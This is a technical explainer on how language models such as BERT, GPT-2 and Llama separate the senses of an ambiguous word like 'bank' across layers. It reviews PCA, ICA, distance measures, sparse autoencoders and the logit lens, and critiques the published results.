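Standardisation has drawbacks in a sense plot. It enlarges coordinates that hardly vary, which may be mostly noise, and shrinks any that vary a lot because of the sense. In the worked example, if the two axes were coordinates, both would have a variance of 1 and PCA would not favour either. Standardisation also rescales each coordinate separately, so it does not remove a nuisance spread over many of them. A hundred coordinates that rise and fall together still form one direction with a variance of 100 out of 768. It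 is probably best to draw the plot with and without standardisation and distrust any separation that appears in only one version.

Larger models have a more extreme version of the problem. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "activation" for a single number in the vector, and calls it massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B the largest was 2,622, against a median of 0.2. Massive activations appear suddenly at an early layer, stay almost constant through most of the network and shrink in the last few layers. Setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B ruined the model, but setting them to their average changed almost nothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that they work as fixed biases and hold no information about the particular text.

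Sun and colleagues distinguish massive activations, which occur at very few tokens, from outlier dimensions, which are large at many. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once massive activations emerge, the vector they dominate keeps nearly the same direction across inputs and later layers. This is why one principal component can capture them so completely. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first component holds 70–99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models, and 97% in GPT-2.

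Those figures are for all tokens of a text pooled. A plot of one word at one reading position can be much less affected by massive activations, depending on the model. In GPT-2, Sun and colleagues found them only at the starting token, so a "bank" later in the sentence should be free of them. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the first component's share fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-8B, one token besides the first, often a digit, sometimes has massive activations too.

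Reading activations at the full stop is risky for the same reason. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations also occur at the first full stop or line break. If some sentences follow an earlier sentence and others don't, the closing full stop has a massive activation only in those that don't. The first component will then separate the two groups almost perfectly, whatever "bank" means. In Mistral-7B and several other models, even "and", "from" and "of" can have massive activations.

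*Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) checks for the effect of vector length by correlating the first component with the length of each vector and by repeating PCA after scaling all vectors to length 1. If a cluster vanishes after scaling, it was largely a difference in length. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that values in Gemma-3 exceed 65,536, which is too large for the common 16-bit number format float16. Saving activations in that format turns these values into infinities, which PCA cannot process.

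### Published pictures of senses

The first well-known sense plots of BERT used t-SNE and UMAP rather than PCA. Both methods arrange points on a page so that each keeps roughly the same near neighbours as in the full space. In *Does BERT Make Any Sense?*, Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues (2019) found that some senses form clearly separate clusters in BERT. Reif and colleagues (2019) did similar work with UMAP. According to the summary in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021), they showed that a word's vectors fall into different clusters in different contexts.

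These methods are good at showing that groups exist, even when no flat projection would separate them. But their axes have no meaning, the distance between two clusters is a poor guide to their distance in the model, and changing the settings can split or merge clusters. Unlike PCA, neither method gives directions, so neither can produce a vector for the difference between "financial" and "river" that one could multiply by the unembedding matrix.

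Vijayakumar, van Genabith and Ostermann (2024), in *Probing Context Localization of Polysemous Words in Pre-trained Language Model Sub-Layers*, applied PCA to BERT in more detail. They recorded three vectors per layer: the output of self-attention, the 3,072 numbers inside the feed-forward network, and the layer's final output. Their main set has 58 short sentences, two for each of 29 words, with the word always second, as in "The newspaper fired its editor in chief". They reduced the vectors to two principal components and measured the squared distance between the two uses of each word:

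| Vector | Squared distance on two components | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | 3.217 | 0.633 |
| Inside the feed-forward network | 3.413 | 0.731 |
| Layer output | 1.195 | 0.861 |

Vijayakumar and colleagues interpret the smaller distance for the layer output as a sign that context has changed it less than the other two vectors. The cosine similarities support this, as expected, since the output includes the running vector that started out identical in both sentences. The PCA distances add little evidence, though. The researchers justify using them by claiming that PCA preserves relative distances, but this holds only if all the components are kept. Keeping only two can shrink distances but not increase them, and the amount of shrinkage varies between pairs. The three kinds of vector also differ in scale, and one has four times as many dimensions as the others.

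The study uses one sentence per sense, so it can't separate the effect of changing the sense from the effect of changing the sentence. Its t-SNE plots show clusters by sense for the short sentences but not for longer ones from news and Wikipedia. However, the plots show the vector of a special token that BERT adds to each text, not the ambiguous word's vector.

### Directions other than the principal components

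If the direction of greatest variance need not be the direction of sense, one can look for directions by another criterion. Yun and colleagues used dictionary learning, which describes each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large set of learned directions:

x ≈ α_1 · Φ_1 + α_2 · Φ_2 + … + α_m · Φ_m

Here the Φs are the directions, which Yun and colleagues call transformer factors, and most of the weights α are zero. There are usually more factors than dimensions, so unlike principal components, they can't all be perpendicular. Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for all layers of a 12-layer BERT, so a factor's weight can be compared across layers, as in a shared PCA fit.

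One factor responded to "left" in the sense of departing. At layer 0, its weight was about the same for every use of "left". By layer 2, the weights for that sense and the others had largely separated, and at layer 4 a single threshold nearly distinguished them. Yun and colleagues tested this on the Brown Corpus, where each word has a part-of-speech label, by using the layer 4 weight to predict whether "left" was a verb. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a BERT model fine-tuned to label parts of speech and 94.1% for an older tagger.

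That is impressive for one number, but the test only separated the verb from every other use. The direction "left", the political "left" and "left" as a noun all count as one class, so the result concerns grammar at least as much as meaning. A direction that separates two noun senses of "bank" would be stronger evidence about meaning. Later work with sparse autoencoders, neural networks that learn a similar dictionary, partly provided such evidence. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) reports that different meanings separate better around the sixth layer, and more clearly in the output of attention than in the residual stream.

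*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applies an older method, independent component analysis (ICA), to "bank" in GPT-2 Small. Like PCA, ICA first centres the data. It then rescales the data so that the variance is 1 in every direction (whitening), which removes the differences in variance that PCA relies on. Finally, it rotates the axes until the distribution of values along each one is as unlike a bell curve as possible.

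In the worked example, the nuisance axis has a bell-shaped distribution and the sense axis has two humps, at −2 and +2. ICA would pick out the sense axis despite its smaller variance. But if the means were at ±0.5, the humps would merge into something very close to a bell curve, and ICA might not find the sense axis.

At each layer, Liu and Han fitted ICA to a million activations from ordinary text, each scaled to length 1 to limit the effect of outliers. The components therefore apply to all words, not just "bank". People then labelled each component by reading the passages that scored highest on it. When a small classifier had to recognise a topic or other concept from a few components, it did consistently better with ICA than with PCA in all three models studied. This suggests that variance is a rather poor guide to meaning.

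The paragraph written for "bank" uses the word four times. Maya stops at a bank to deposit a check, sits on "the grassy bank" by a river, and reflects on the word: "first a bank with counters, accounts, and vaults, then a bank of earth". The five components with the strongest scores are listed for each use at each layer.

Before the first layer, the four lists are identical, with a component labelled "Bank, Mortgage" at the top, but they diverge in later layers. At layer 8, the strongest component for the grassy bank is "Water". At layer 10, its list includes "Crouch, Sit" and "Body Movement", while the list for the first financial use includes "Department" and "Investment". Other components at the same token encode that it follows "the" or "a", appears early in the document, or repeats an earlier word. Liu and Han conclude that ICA doesn't reduce the ambiguity to one "financial versus river"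 direction, and that each use is a changing mixture of components.

The fourth "bank" refers to a river edge, but its list at layer 10 still includes "Department" and "Investment" because GPT-2 has processed "counters, accounts, and vaults, then a" but not yet "of earth". A researcher who labelled this sentence "river" would average a largely financial activation into the river centroid.

Some of the lists also seem to reflect the topic more than the sense. At layer 8, "Water" is among the top five for the second financial use, which comes soon after the river scene, but not for the second river use. A layer-6 component labelled "Financial" is active at "bank" and stays active around "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". The paragraph has no control word in place of "bank", so we can't tell how much of each mixture comes from the word itself.

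Four uses are also very few. A component unrelated to sense has a one in three chance of placing both financial uses on the same side of both river uses. GPT-2 Small has up to 768 components per layer, so a researcher who searched them all could find hundreds that split these four uses by sense just by chance. A convincing test would need many labelled sentences that the researcher had not used to choose the component.

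## How far apart the senses are at each layer

A two-dimensional plot can hide a difference between senses, so researchers also measure the separation in the full space. They may compute the distance between the sense centroids, compare the similarity of individual activations within and across senses, or count how many new sentences fall closer to the correct centroid. These measures can give very different impressions of the same activations.

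### Distance, similarity and classification

The cosine distance between two centroids is:

d(μ_1, μ_2) = 1 − (μ_1 · μ_2) / (‖μ_1‖ · ‖μ_2‖)

The cosine distance between two sense centroids ranges from 0 when they point the same way to 2 when they point in opposite directions. Two centroids can be 0.1 apart whether the activations form two tight groups or overlap almost completely.

Same-sense similarity is the average cosine similarity over pairs of sentences that use "bank" in one sense, and cross-sense similarity is the average over pairs with one sentence from each sense. The difference between them has a simple relation to the centroids. Scale every activation to length 1, and let u_1 and u_2 be the true centroids of the scaled activations. If both senses count equally and no sentence forms a pair with itself, then on average:

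same-sense similarity − cross-sense similarity = ½ · ‖u_1 − u_2‖²

Leaving out the self-pairs also removes the sampling noise that inflates a measured distance between centroids.

In nearest-centroid classification, the researcher computes the centroids from some of the sentences and assigns each held-out sentence to the sense with the closer centroid. With two equally common senses, guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy takes the scatter into account, but once it reaches 100% it can't show the senses moving further apart. It can also be high because the two senses' sentences differ in topic or template.

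Different measures can give very different impressions of how separate two senses are. In the invented example of sampling noise, activations lie about 20 units from their centroid, and the true centroids are 5 units apart. Two financial uses of "bank" are then typically 28.3 units apart, and a financial and a river use 28.7, so pairwise distances barely separate the senses. The sense accounts for only 1.5% of the total variance. But if the scatter is the same in all 768 coordinates, the activations spread by only 0.72 units along the line between the centroids, and the halfway point is 2.5 units from each centroid. A classifier with the exact centroids would be right 99.97% of the time, and one with centroids estimated from ten sentences per sense would be right about 95% of the time.

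Marques and colleagues use the silhouette score, which compares an activation's average distance to its own group (a) with its average distance to the other group (b):

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score ranges from −1 to 1, and in the example it would be about 0.015. With three or more groups, the standard version computes b from only the nearest other group, so adding a group can change the scores of the existing groups. Marques and colleagues therefore compare two groups at a time.

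Small differences in distance may also explain why senses are hard to find without labels. According to Marques and colleagues' literature review, Mosolova and colleagues (2025) found that no fully unsupervised clustering method did better than putting all uses of a word into one cluster. A clustering method lacks the labelled centroids that give a classifier the relevant direction, so it has to find that direction among hundreds of others.

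### Sense centroids as classifiers

Nearest-centroid classification of word senses is older than BERT. *Language Modelling Makes Sense* (Loureiro and Jorge, 2019) traces it to work with two earlier neural networks, context2vec (2016) and ELMo (2018). For each sense, researchers averaged the vectors of the words labelled with that sense in SemCor, then gave each test word the sense with the nearest average. This performed about as well as IMS, an established system that did not use vectors from a language model.

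SemCor has examples for only 16% of WordNet's senses. Loureiro and Jorge gave each missing sense the average of its synonyms' centroids. If the synonyms had no examples either, they used the average for senses under the same more general concept, and as a last resort the average for a broad category such as "animal". Filling the gaps this way raised the F1 score on a standard test set from 68.9% to 73.8% with BERT and from 63.0% to 68.1% with ELMo. Most of BERT's gain came from recall, since precision rose only from 72.4% to 73.8%.

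For these scores, the system is given the word and its part of speech, so for the noun "bank" it compares only the senses of that noun. When Loureiro and Jorge dropped this restriction and allowed any WordNet sense, BERT's score fell from 73.8% to 42.7%. Evidently, the centroid for the correct sense can be closer to a new use of the word than the centroids for the word's other senses, without being the closest of all centroids.

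Topic can mislead this kind of classifier. *Does BERT Make Any Sense?* compares each use with single labelled sentences instead of centroids, and one of its errors confuses a grass bank and a river bank. The nearest labelled sentence had the wrong sense but shared a military context with the test sentence. Averaging many sentences reduces such errors, but not if most of the sentences for a sense share a topic.

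*Language Modelling Makes Sense* builds its BERT centroids from the sum of the top four layers, so its scores show that the senses are separable in that sum but not at which layer they begin to separate. A researcher comparing layers by cosine similarity first has to account for how similar unrelated words are at each layer.

### Why unrelated words look similar

Activations tend to point in similar directions, a property called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) gives the example of a model in which two random words have an average cosine similarity of 0.99. If uses of one word average 0.95 in that model, they are unusually different from each other, even though 0.95 on its own would suggest that the model hardly distinguishes the word's contexts.

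Ethayarajh measured this in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, the average similarity of random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and then rose to almost 1 in the last layer. The correction is to compute this average separately for each layer, as a baseline, and subtract it:

adjusted similarity = similarity − baseline

With this adjustment, a word's similarity to itself across contexts fell with depth in all three models. The words "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values, though they are not ambiguous in the way "bank" is. Varied contexts alone can spread a word's activations, so low self-similarity is poor evidence of multiple senses. A better test is to compare pairs of uses that share a sense with pairs that don't.

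Ethayarajh also found that, after a similar adjustment, a single direction explained less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors, and concluded that these models do not simply assign each use one of a finite number of sense vectors. That seems right, but the senses can still differ clearly. In the example above, the sense explains 1.5% of the variance, and a classifier can still identify it almost every time.

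Subtracting the baseline has a drawback when one compares layers. Suppose every activation is a shared vector c plus an individual part u, where u is perpendicular to c and has the same length for every word. If B is the baseline, and the individual parts of random words are perpendicular on average, then:

cos(x, y) − B = (1 − B) · cos(u_x, u_y)

The adjusted similarity is 0.4 times the similarity of the individual parts when the baseline is 0.6, but only 0.01 times that similarity when the baseline is 0.99. The same difference between senses would therefore look forty times smaller in a layer with the higher baseline. An adjusted similarity can't exceed 1 − B, so in GPT-2's last layer, where B is close to 1, it has to be near 0 or negative however much the activations vary with context. Ethayarajh describes words in that layer as almost maximally context-specific because their adjusted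 self-similarity is near 0. Subtracting the average activation before computing the cosines avoids this problem because it removes c.

How anisotropy changes from layer to layer also depends on the model. Scott and colleagues cite work by Razzhigaev and colleagues (2024) in which it peaks in the middle layers of decoders, so a baseline measured in one layer or model can't be used for another.

### One hundred homonyms in twenty models

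Ma and colleagues measured how far apart word senses are in 21 models from four families, and tested 20 of the models on English. They used 100 English homonyms with two senses each and ten sentences per sense, so each word has 45 pairs of sentences within each sense and 100 pairs across the two. For half of the words, both senses are the same part of speech.

They used angles instead of cosines, because a given change in cosine means a larger change in angle near 1 than near 0. Going from 0.99 to 1 closes an angle of 8 degrees, while going from 0 to 0.01 closes about half a degree. Their angular similarity is 90 minus the angle in degrees:

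AngSim(x, y) = 90 − arccos(cos(x, y)) · 180/π

The disambiguation score, or D-score, is the adjusted same-sense similarity minus the adjusted cross-sense similarity:

D = (AngSim_same − Baseline_same) − (AngSim_cross − Baseline_cross)

The baselines are the angular similarities of other words chosen at random from the same pairs of sentences. Suppose uses of "bank" are 40 degrees apart on average within a sense and 60 degrees across senses, while the random words are 75 degrees apart in the same-sense pairs and 78 degrees in the different-sense pairs. The D-score is then (60 − 40) − (78 − 75) = 17.

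The baselines mainly remove differences that also show up in the rest of the sentence, such as topic. Ma and colleagues present them as a correction for anisotropy, but anisotropy raises both baselines by about the same amount, so most of it cancels out. The baselines do not remove the effect of scale, because two senses can't be 17 degrees apart in a layer where all activations lie within 8 degrees of each other.

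The best layers and scores for ten of the models were:

| Model | Type | Layers | Best layer | D-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deberta-v3-large | encoder | 24 | 12 | 25.32 |
| bert-large-uncased | encoder | 24 | 15 | 20.81 |
| roberta-large | encoder | 24 | 21 | 13.04 |
| xlm-roberta-base | encoder | 12 | 10 | 7.82 |
| gpt2 | decoder | 12 | 9 | 9.57 |
| gpt2-xl | decoder | 48 | 48 | 15.83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | decoder | 28 | 6 | 16.86 |
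| Llama-3.1-8B | decoder | 32 | 6 | 16.87 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | decoder | 28 | 8 | 15.11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | decoder | 28 | 8 | 13.99 |

The depth at which the senses are farthest apart varies by model. In the three Llama 3 models, the separation peaks in the first quarter of the network, falls in the middle layers and rises slightly again near the end. It peaks between 29% and 39% of the way through the Qwen models, and in the last third of the GPT-2 models. Scott and colleagues used a different measure and found that distances in three decoders were largest in the middle layers and smaller in the late layers.

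Even within one model, the best depth can change with the language. Llama-3.1-8B peaked at layer 6 for English homonyms and at layer 24 for Chinese ones, where it scored only 6.65. But a different model wrote the Chinese sentences, so the language may not be the only cause.

The peak at gpt2-xl's last layer may be partly an artefact of the software. The Transformers library, which Ma and colleagues cite as the source of their models, normally returns the last layer's output with the final normalisation applied and the other layers' outputs without it. If they used these outputs, the vectors from layers 47 and 48 are not directly comparable.

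Model size did not predict the score well. gpt2-medium scored lower than the smallest GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same, and the three Qwen models did not differ significantly.

Part of speech mattered most at fairly early layers. In nearly every model, the advantage of English homonyms whose senses differ in part of speech was most reliable at an earlier layer than the best D-score. This suggests that decoders and encoders alike separate a verb from an adjective before they finish separating the meanings, although the study doesn't test that order directly. (The paper's conclusion states that senses with the same part of speech are easier to separate, but its results show the opposite.)

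### How much of the encoders' lead is right context

DeBERTa-v3-large has the highest D-score in the study, with 434 million parameters compared with 8 billion in Llama-3.1-8B. An obvious explanation is that only an encoder can use the words after a homonym when representing it.

But all the encoders have this advantage, and many of them do poorly. The RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa models score between 7.8 and 13.0, below every Llama and Qwen model. DeBERTa-v3-base scores 24.44 and roberta-base 11.36, although according to Ma and colleagues they had the same training data. The training task may account for some of the difference, since DeBERTa-v3 learns to detect words that another network has replaced and RoBERTa learns to fill in hidden words, but the models differ in other ways too.

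Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Semantics and Where to Find Them*, tested right context more directly. They used Word in Context (WiC), a set of sentence pairs that share a word, used with either the same meaning or different meanings. For each of the 32 layers of Llama 2, they computed the cosine similarity of the word's two activations and classified the pair as "same" if the similarity exceeded a threshold. They set each layer's threshold on 638 pairs and tested it on 1,400 others. They also standardised the activations to reduce anisotropy.

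| Model and reading position | Best layer | Accuracy | Without standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, the word in the sentence | 11 | 63.6% | 60.9% |
| Llama 2, the word in a repeated sentence | 8 | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Llama 2, the end of a prompt for the word's meaning | 21 | 72.7% | 71.1% |
| BERT-large, the word in the sentence | 22 | 71.0% | 67.8% |

Random guessing would give 50%, and people reach about 80%. Repeating the sentence, which lets Llama 2 also use the words after the target, cut its 7.4-point gap to BERT-large by 4.5 points. For nouns, Llama 2 reached 72.7%, above BERT-large's 70.7%. For verbs, it rose from 58.7% to 65.6%, still below BERT-large's 71.5%. So access to the words after the target explains a good part of BERT-large's lead, though repetition also changes the task for the model, and BERT-large is only one encoder.

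Sense centroids can also be used for WiC. *LIAAD at SemDeep-5 Challenge* (2019) describes matching each use of the word to its nearest sense centroid and checking whether the two senses are the same. Liu and colleagues list a system by Loureiro and Jorge at 67.7%, slightly below Llama 2 with repetition.

Liu and colleagues conclude that lower layers of Llama 2 represent word meaning and higher layers prepare the prediction. At the word itself, accuracy rose in the lower layers and then declined, but stayed above chance. Accuracy increased steadily with depth when they used the activation just before the second copy of the word, where the model is about to predict it. In late layers, the sense seems easier to find there than at the word itself.

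The early peak fits the results for Llama 3. It is also harder to attribute to anisotropy, because a separate threshold for each layer largely cancels a uniform change in the scale of the similarities, whereas such a change alters the D-score directly. The exact layer of the peak is less certain. With 1,400 pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the ranking of neighbouring layers can easily change. Standardisation also moved the best layer from 6 to 11 for the unrepeated sentences.

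### What two uses share because they are the same word

A high similarity between the financial and river uses of "bank" may only reflect the shared token. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much similarity comes from the word and how much from its meaning. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor and compared four kinds of sentence pair, which the following examples illustrate:

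| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (river) and "bank" (river) | "bank" (river) and "bank" (money) |
| Different word | "buy" and "purchase" | "bank" and "violin" |

The comparison covered nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. It used the activations inside the MLP (3,072 per layer in GPT-2), not the residual stream. In every model, pairs with the same word and different meanings were more similar than pairs with different words and the same meaning.

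Their lexical contribution ratio is the gap between those two conditions, divided by the full range:

R = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (same word, same meaning − different word, different meaning)

If sharing the word adds W to the similarity, and sharing the meaning adds M, this becomes:

R = (W − M) / (W + M)

In GPT-2, R fell from 0.735 at the first layer to 0.290 at the last. Under this simple additive model, sharing the word adds about 6.5 times as much as sharing the meaning at the first layer, and 1.8 times as much at the last. Ait Hou and Hwa checked the additive model and found interactions below 0.04 in every language model. These interactions are small in absolute terms, but the gap between the two conditions in LLaMA-2-70B is only 0.041.

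The architecture makes such an effect likely. Two uses of a token start from the same embedding, while two synonyms start from different ones, so the layers have to produce most of the synonyms' similarity. WordNet synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, which makes the effect of meaning look smaller than it is.

Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do more than carry over the similarity of the embeddings, because R at the first layer is higher than the same ratio for raw embeddings in every decoder they checked. But in GPT-2 the difference is small (0.735 versus 0.713), and R falls to 0.629 by the second layer. The results would look much the same if the layers gradually reduced a similarity that was already in the embeddings.

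In a study of "bank" alone, the shared word is a problem mainly for raw cosines. A similarity of 0.9 between the two sense centroids may come largely from the token. The token raises same-sense and cross-sense similarity alike, so its effect largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other, as it does in the sense offsets.

### Sparse autoencoders and features that blend senses

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. It has two steps:

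f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Here x is the activation, and f is a list of feature strengths. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most entries of f at zero. Researchers hope that each feature then corresponds to one concept, unlike the model's neurons, which often respond to several.

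Ait Hou and Hwa tested existing autoencoders for GPT-2's residual stream. For each ambiguous word, they counted the frequently active features whose responses to the two senses differed by less than half a standard deviation. At the five layers they tested, 18–32% of the frequently active features blended the senses in this way. With autoencoders for Pythia-410M, another decoder-only model, the range was 19–36%. Increasing the GPT-2 dictionary from about 32,000 to 128,000 features made little difference.

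The autoencoders could still separate the senses despite these figures. A dictionary with one feature for the word "bank" and others for money and water would count as partly blended, even though its features would distinguish the senses. In Ait Hou and Hwa's most striking example, one feature at layer 8 responds to 232 different words regardless of sense, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They interpret it as a feature for word form, but a feature that is active for so many unrelated words can't identify any one of them.

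Filtering out blended neurons helped a little. Ait Hou and Hwa trained classifiers to recognise the senses of the 20 nouns in CoarseWSD-20 from GPT-2's MLP neurons:

| Neurons used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The 25% most selective for sense | 89.8% |
| All | 88.3% |
| Sense-blind only | 83.6% |

The gain over using all neurons is 1.5 points. The paper doesn't state that only the training sentences were used to select neurons, and if others were used, part of this gain could come from the selection. The 83.6% is perhaps more informative. Many small differences, each too weak to make a neuron count as selective, may add up to a usable signal, as in the worked example. But some senses in CoarseWSD-20 are much more common than others, so a classifier can also do fairly well by favouring a word's most common sense.

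Filtering had a similarly modest effect on ROME, a method for changing a fact in a model's weights. When Ait Hou and Hwa restricted the change to sense-selective neurons, a score measuring how well it affected one sense but not the other rose from 0.519 to 0.540.

They also tried to remove word form by treating it as a set of directions. For each of 62 words, they subtracted the average activation of its synonyms from the word's own average, then applied PCA to the differences. Removing the first 20 components reportedly lowered R from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. This result needs checking, because the changes printed for the two similarities would widen the gap rather than narrow it.

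### How long the token itself can be recovered

Another way to follow the word form is to test whether a linear classifier can recover the token from its activation. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained such a classifier for each layer of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. The classifier applied a learned linear map to the activation and chose the token whose row in the input embedding matrix was closest to the result.

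The token was easy to identify in the earliest layers. Accuracy was lowest in roughly the middle half of the network, recovered partly in later layers, and fell again near the end. So the model does not steadily replace the token's identity with meaning. Performance on several tests of sentence meaning also dipped at mid-depth, which suggests that losing the word form does not automatically improve the representation of meaning.

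Ait Hou and Hwa's ratio doesn't fall steadily either. In LLaMA-2-13B it was 0.911 at the first layer, 0.262 at layer 10, 0.476 at layer 20 and 0.261 at the last layer. The studies can't be compared layer by layer, because one measures similarity inside the MLP and the other measures what a classifier can recover from the residual stream. A token may still be easy to recover even when it contributes little to the cosine similarity.

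Together, the D-scores and the results from Rizwan and colleagues suggest that a word's senses can separate while its token is still fairly easy to recover. Llama-3.2-3B separates English homonyms best at layer 6 of 28, before the middle layers, where the token is hardest to identify. The layer 6 centroids for the money and river senses of "bank" could therefore differ clearly while both keep a strong trace of the token.

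## Reading a sense centroid as words through the unembedding matrix

Distances between centroids can show that a model separates the senses of "bank", but not what distinguishes them. The unembedding matrix may help, because it turns any vector of the right size into a ranked list of tokens. For example, a researcher can apply it to the financial centroid after layer 6 and see whether "money" or "loan" ranks near the top. This takes only a few lines of code, but interpreting the result is harder, because the matrix produces a top ten for every vector, including pure noise.

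### The logit lens

A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*. The post takes activations from the middle of the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per activation, and treats them as if they came from the last layer. *VISIT* (2023) gives the formula, which in the notation used here is:

LL(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

Applying the unembedding matrix to the last layer's activation gives the model's actual prediction. For an earlier layer's activation, it gives the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

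The top tokens in the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. In later layers they tended to be words of the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses, often close to the final prediction well before the last layer. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", an intermediate guess was "oreceptor", which changed to the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

The architecture doesn't guarantee that this works. nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still make the same predictions, but the lens would produce nonsense. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Each layer adds to the running vector, so a layer can easily learn to leave it mostly unchanged. Training also penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Both reasons are plausible, but the post doesn't test them. The plain lens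 works badly on some other models, and researchers have developed corrected versions.

The post's most important observation for a study of word senses is that the lists almost never look like the input. At "bank", the lens mostly shows guesses about the word after "bank". The input token usually drops out of the top guesses after the first layer, although it often still ranks in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. One test text mentioned what people sometimes mean by "plasma" and then repeated the phrase "when people say plasma" in a second sentence. The model predicted the second "plasma" correctly, but the word reached the top of the list only in the last layers. The information needed to copy it must have been somewhere in the earlier activations, even though the top guesses there didn't show it.

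### Decoding an average

To read a sense centroid, a researcher does the following at each layer:

1. Average the activations at "bank" over the sentences with one sense.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to the average.
3. Multiply the result by W_U.
4. Sort the 50,257 logits and list the top ten or twenty tokens.

One could also decode each sentence separately and then average the logits. The results differ because the normalisation divides each activation by its own scale. Let c_i be the activation in sentence i after subtracting the mean of its 768 numbers, and let s_i be the standard deviation of those numbers. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, the two procedures are:

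average of the decodings = W_U · (average of c_i / s_i)

decoding of the average = W_U · (average of c_i) / s_μ

where s_μ is the standard deviation of the numbers in the centroid. In the first formula every sentence has the same weight. In the second, sentences with long activations count for more.

This can change the order of the tokens. Suppose one sentence has a scale of 1 and dot products before normalisation of 4 for "money" and 0 for "loan", and another has a scale of 4 and dot products of 0 and 8. Averaging the decodings gives (4/1 + 0/4)/2 = 2 for "money" and (0/1 + 8/4)/2 = 1 for "loan", so "money" comes first. Averaging before normalisation gives 2 for "money" and 4 for "loan", and since both are divided by the same s_μ, "loan" comes first.

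If the scales are similar across sentences, as is likely for one word at one reading position, the order should change little. A massive activation in only some of the sentences would make a large difference. The logits from a centroid also tend to be more spread out than the averaged logits, because averaging cancels much of the scatter and normalisation then restores the centroid to full length. Probabilities from a decoded centroid can therefore overstate the model's confidence in a typical sentence, which is a good reason to report ranks instead.

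### Why the centroid hides what the offset shows

An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows what can go wrong. Suppose the word mean for "bank" gives the logits in the first row below, and the financial offset adds 3 to "money" and subtracts 3 from "river":

| | bank | money | river | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word mean | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Financial offset | 0 | +3 | −3 | 0 |
| River offset | 0 | −3 | +3 | 0 |
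| Financial centroid | 10 | 5 | −1 | 6 |
| River centroid | 10 | −1 | 5 | 6 |

The top two tokens at both centroids are "bank" and "the", in that order, so they don't distinguish the two senses. But the probability of "money" is about 400 times higher at the financial centroid (0.66%) than at the river centroid (0.0016%). "Money" and "river" rank first in the offsets because the logits that the two centroids share cancel out.

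The two offsets point in opposite directions, so the tokens at the top of one list are at the bottom of the other. A convincing financial list and a convincing river list are better than one, but they describe the two ends of a single direction, so they aren't independent results.

The table adds up only if every row uses the same normalisation scale. The logits of an offset d should therefore be:

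offset logits = W_U · (γ ⊙ (d − mean of d) / s)

Here γ is the learned scale for each coordinate, ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and s is one fixed number per layer, such as the standard deviation of the word mean's coordinates. The learned shift cancels because it is the same for the centroid and the word mean.

Putting the offset itself through the normalisation is an easy mistake. The normalisation would stretch it to the length of a full activation, however short it was. If the word mean's scale is 20 times the offset's, the +3 and −3 in the table become +60 and −60. A tiny offset of sampling noise would look as strong as a real one, and effect sizes would not be comparable across layers. The normalisation would also add the learned shift, which favours the same tokens in every list and can change their order.

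### Mean-centring in GPT-2 XL

Something very like the four-token example happens in a real model. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, had GPT-3.5 write 200 very short stories in each of three genres. They ran the stories through GPT-2 XL, averaged the activations for each genre over all token positions, and decoded the averages. Then they subtracted the average activation for a sample of web text like GPT-2's training data and decoded again. At layer 29, the top five tokens were:

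| | Fantasy | Sci-fi | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful | unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense, fateful |
| After subtraction | enchanted, mystical, magical, awakened, sorce | humankind, humanity, mankind, millennia, interstellar | exhilar, victorious, triumph, cheering, triumphant |

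The explanation that Jorgensen and colleagues offer is that each activation is a sum of three parts:

x_i = α_i · f + b + v_i

The vector f stands for the genre, b is the same for all text, and v_i is whatever else varies. Averaging cancels the v_i and leaves f and b. Since b is large, it determines the top of the list unless we subtract it.

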